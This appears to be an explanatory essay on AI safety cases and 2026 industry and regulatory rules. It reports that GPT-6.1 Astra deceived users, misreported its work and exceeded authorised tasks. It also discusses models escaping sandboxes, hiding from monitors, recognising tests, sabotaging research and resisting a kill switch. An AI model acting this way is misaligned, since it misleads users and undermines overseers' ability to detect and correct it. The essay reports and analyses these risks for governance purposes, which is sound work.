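A safety case can also fail because its safeguards are less independent than they look. Suppose a company's monitor misses 1 per cent of staged escapes from a sandbox. If 30 agents really escape and the same rate holds, the monitor will miss 0.3 of them on average. But an agent clever enough to get out may also be better at hiding, which the staged escapes would not have tested. If the monitor misses half of the real escapes, 15 agents get away unnoticed.

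The evidence may be misleading if models recognise when they are being tested. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has also warned about this, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

Finally, people may write a safety case to justify a conclusion they have already reached. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that they had missed the danger largely because everyone assumed the aircraft was safe. They had relied on its record of more than 30 years of flying, which the safety case was supposed to check.

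### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is based on the same idea. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, the argument a developer should make depends on what its model can do. If the model could help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, the developer should make a "strong argument" that its users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If a company relies heavily on a model that could sabotage its work, it should make a strong argument that the model will not commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the chance of a later global catastrophe.

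For early models, a developer can address the risk of sabotage by showing that the model isn't capable of it, which bounds the worst case. This becomes harder to show as models improve, so the developer also needs restrictions on what the model can reach, monitoring, and evidence that it doesn't tend to deceive people. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. A company that can reliably detect sabotage has therefore ruled out most of the worst cases.

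Anthropic notes that once AI systems can automate most AI research, they might also do much of the work behind risk assessments. It wants developers at that stage to consider carefully whether the systems have manipulated the evidence about themselves.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. It argues that the world could become less safe if it stopped while less careful companies carried on. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

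Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Roughly, this is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or whose help doubles the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are as good. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

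*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about these limits is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but the policy still allows the company to go ahead with a dangerous model when its argument is weak and its competitors are close behind.

Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument. Every three to six months, its experts write a report on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the report is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the decision depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The report needs outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and the published version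 omits important information, or if the trust asks for a review.

In February Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. This was sensible, because the company took the precaution without waiting to settle the question.

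### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI published its own guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face attack. The guidelines call for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

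The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the precautions in the guidelines. Developers should penalise models for cheating, measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and block a run if that rate is too high. They should keep records that agents can't alter. A monitor should alert the person on duty and pause a run automatically before it does harm. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

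IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that each of them should be able to veto the training run. This shifts the burden of proof inside the company, because a leader with doubts can stop the run without persuading the others, although they all still work for a company that wants to train the model.

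By 18 November OpenAI had started using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It admits that it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so in training it depends heavily on limiting what a badly behaved model could do.

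Outsiders have begun to check some of the claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it presented as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the work of one of them, Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for working against the company.
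- Models do not do so in demanding tests.
- They have not tried to during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman had promised evaluators the same access as an employee, and these assessors have less.

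### Does any rule require mechanistic understanding?

The table compares the rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule and status | Who shows what to whom | Before which step | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice; in force | Developers of models with systemic risk report tests and risk assessments to the AI Office | Putting the model on the market | Track record in tests, and why the remaining risk is acceptable |
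| California SB 53; in force | Large developers publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Release, with regular reports on internal use | Whatever their own assessments call for |
| Illinois SB 315; audits from 2028 | Developers open their practices to auditors | No particular step; yearly | Depends on the audit |
| White House Accord; voluntary | Six companies answer to an external auditor and a board committee | No legal condition on any step | Whether internal controls work |
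| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4; voluntary | Experts make an argument to company leaders, who publish most of it | Regular reports, with extra ones for much more capable models | Track record, worst-case bounds, detection |
| OpenAI's guidelines; voluntary, in use but still developing | Training teams make a safety case to senior leaders | Continuing a reinforcement learning run | Track record, containment, detection |

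None of these rules requires mechanistic understanding before training or release, and it appears only as one source of evidence. Anthropic plans to use interpretability in assessing its models' behaviour, and Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, will analyse models' internals to help monitor training. OpenAI also wants investigators to look for the root cause of an incident, but only after it has happened.

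OpenAI's latest proposal would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it could do far more than people can understand. Before passing each set level of capability, a company would have to prove that it has adequate safeguards. For the first level, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model does.

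This standard concerns whether people can follow a model's actions, so a developer could meet it without explaining the underlying computations. The levels are hard to set. OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next level. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

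### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In the best-known decision to withhold a model in 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It announced the decision on 28 September, saying the model had done badly in internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

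Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect, in that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. But OpenAI didn't yet know why the model had got worse, and planned to investigate.

OpenAI therefore relied on track-record knowledge when it compared the behaviour of two models and withheld the one that did worse, without knowing why it did worse. A rule that let companies release a model until somebody could explain why it was dangerous would have allowed the release. Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide on similar grounds, but she worked for a regulator, while OpenAI was judging its own product.

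The decision is weaker evidence that the new safety cases work. OpenAI published the safety-case guidelines the same day, and they don't cover release. The company had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. According to Mowshowitz, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A harder test would be whether OpenAI held back a model that its users liked but that endangered everyone else.

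OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. If the company doesn't find the cause of the fault, it will have to rely on the next round of tests to show that it's gone. But a model may learn to pass the tests without becoming more honest.

### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks most regulators put too much weight on tests before release. Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that nobody can foresee every task that people will give a model, every tool it will use and every setting it will work in. A tester can't find out what a model will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. Stoica would keep tests as a baseline, but he wants independent experts to assess models continuously in real use. Companies would have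 stronger duties if their systems were more autonomous or affected more people, and some legal protection if they reported incidents and fixed them quickly. (He has an interest in the matter, since he co-founded Arena, a company that evaluates AI models.)

He is right about the limits of testing, which also led drug regulators to watch for rare side effects after approval.

Stoica's comparison with people is less convincing. He argues that society doesn't lock up everyone who could commit a crime, so it should regulate what AI systems do rather than what they could do. But one person can do only limited damage, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Stoica also accepts that people have to qualify before they fly an airliner or perform surgery, because a mistake could kill someone before anyone could correct it.

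Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, argues that the company guarantees failures by fixing problems only after they emerge, Tom's Hardware reports. He cites an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wants AI to have overlapping safeguards like those in nuclear plants and aviation, because an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a single meltdown. His point about models that recognise tests is also a reason to monitor them in use. He and Stoica distrust tests for similar reasons, but Robinson wants more protection in place before anything goes wrong.

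Whether monitoring is enough depends on how quickly the harm happens and whether anyone can undo it. If a chatbot gives slightly wrong advice about a common medicine, reports from doctors could reveal the pattern within weeks, and the company could correct the model for all users in a day. Some patients might be hurt in the meantime, but tests before release might never have included that medicine. If a model instead gives a terrorist the missing step for a biological weapon, an alarm an hour later is too late, because nobody can take the information back. The company needs good evidence before release that its safeguards will block the answer.

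How a company releases a model also affects what it needs to know beforehand. If customers use the model through the company's own computers, the company can watch for misuse, add safeguards and switch the model off. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machines and remove the safeguards. The company can't monitor or recall those copies, so it has to find any unacceptable danger before it publishes.
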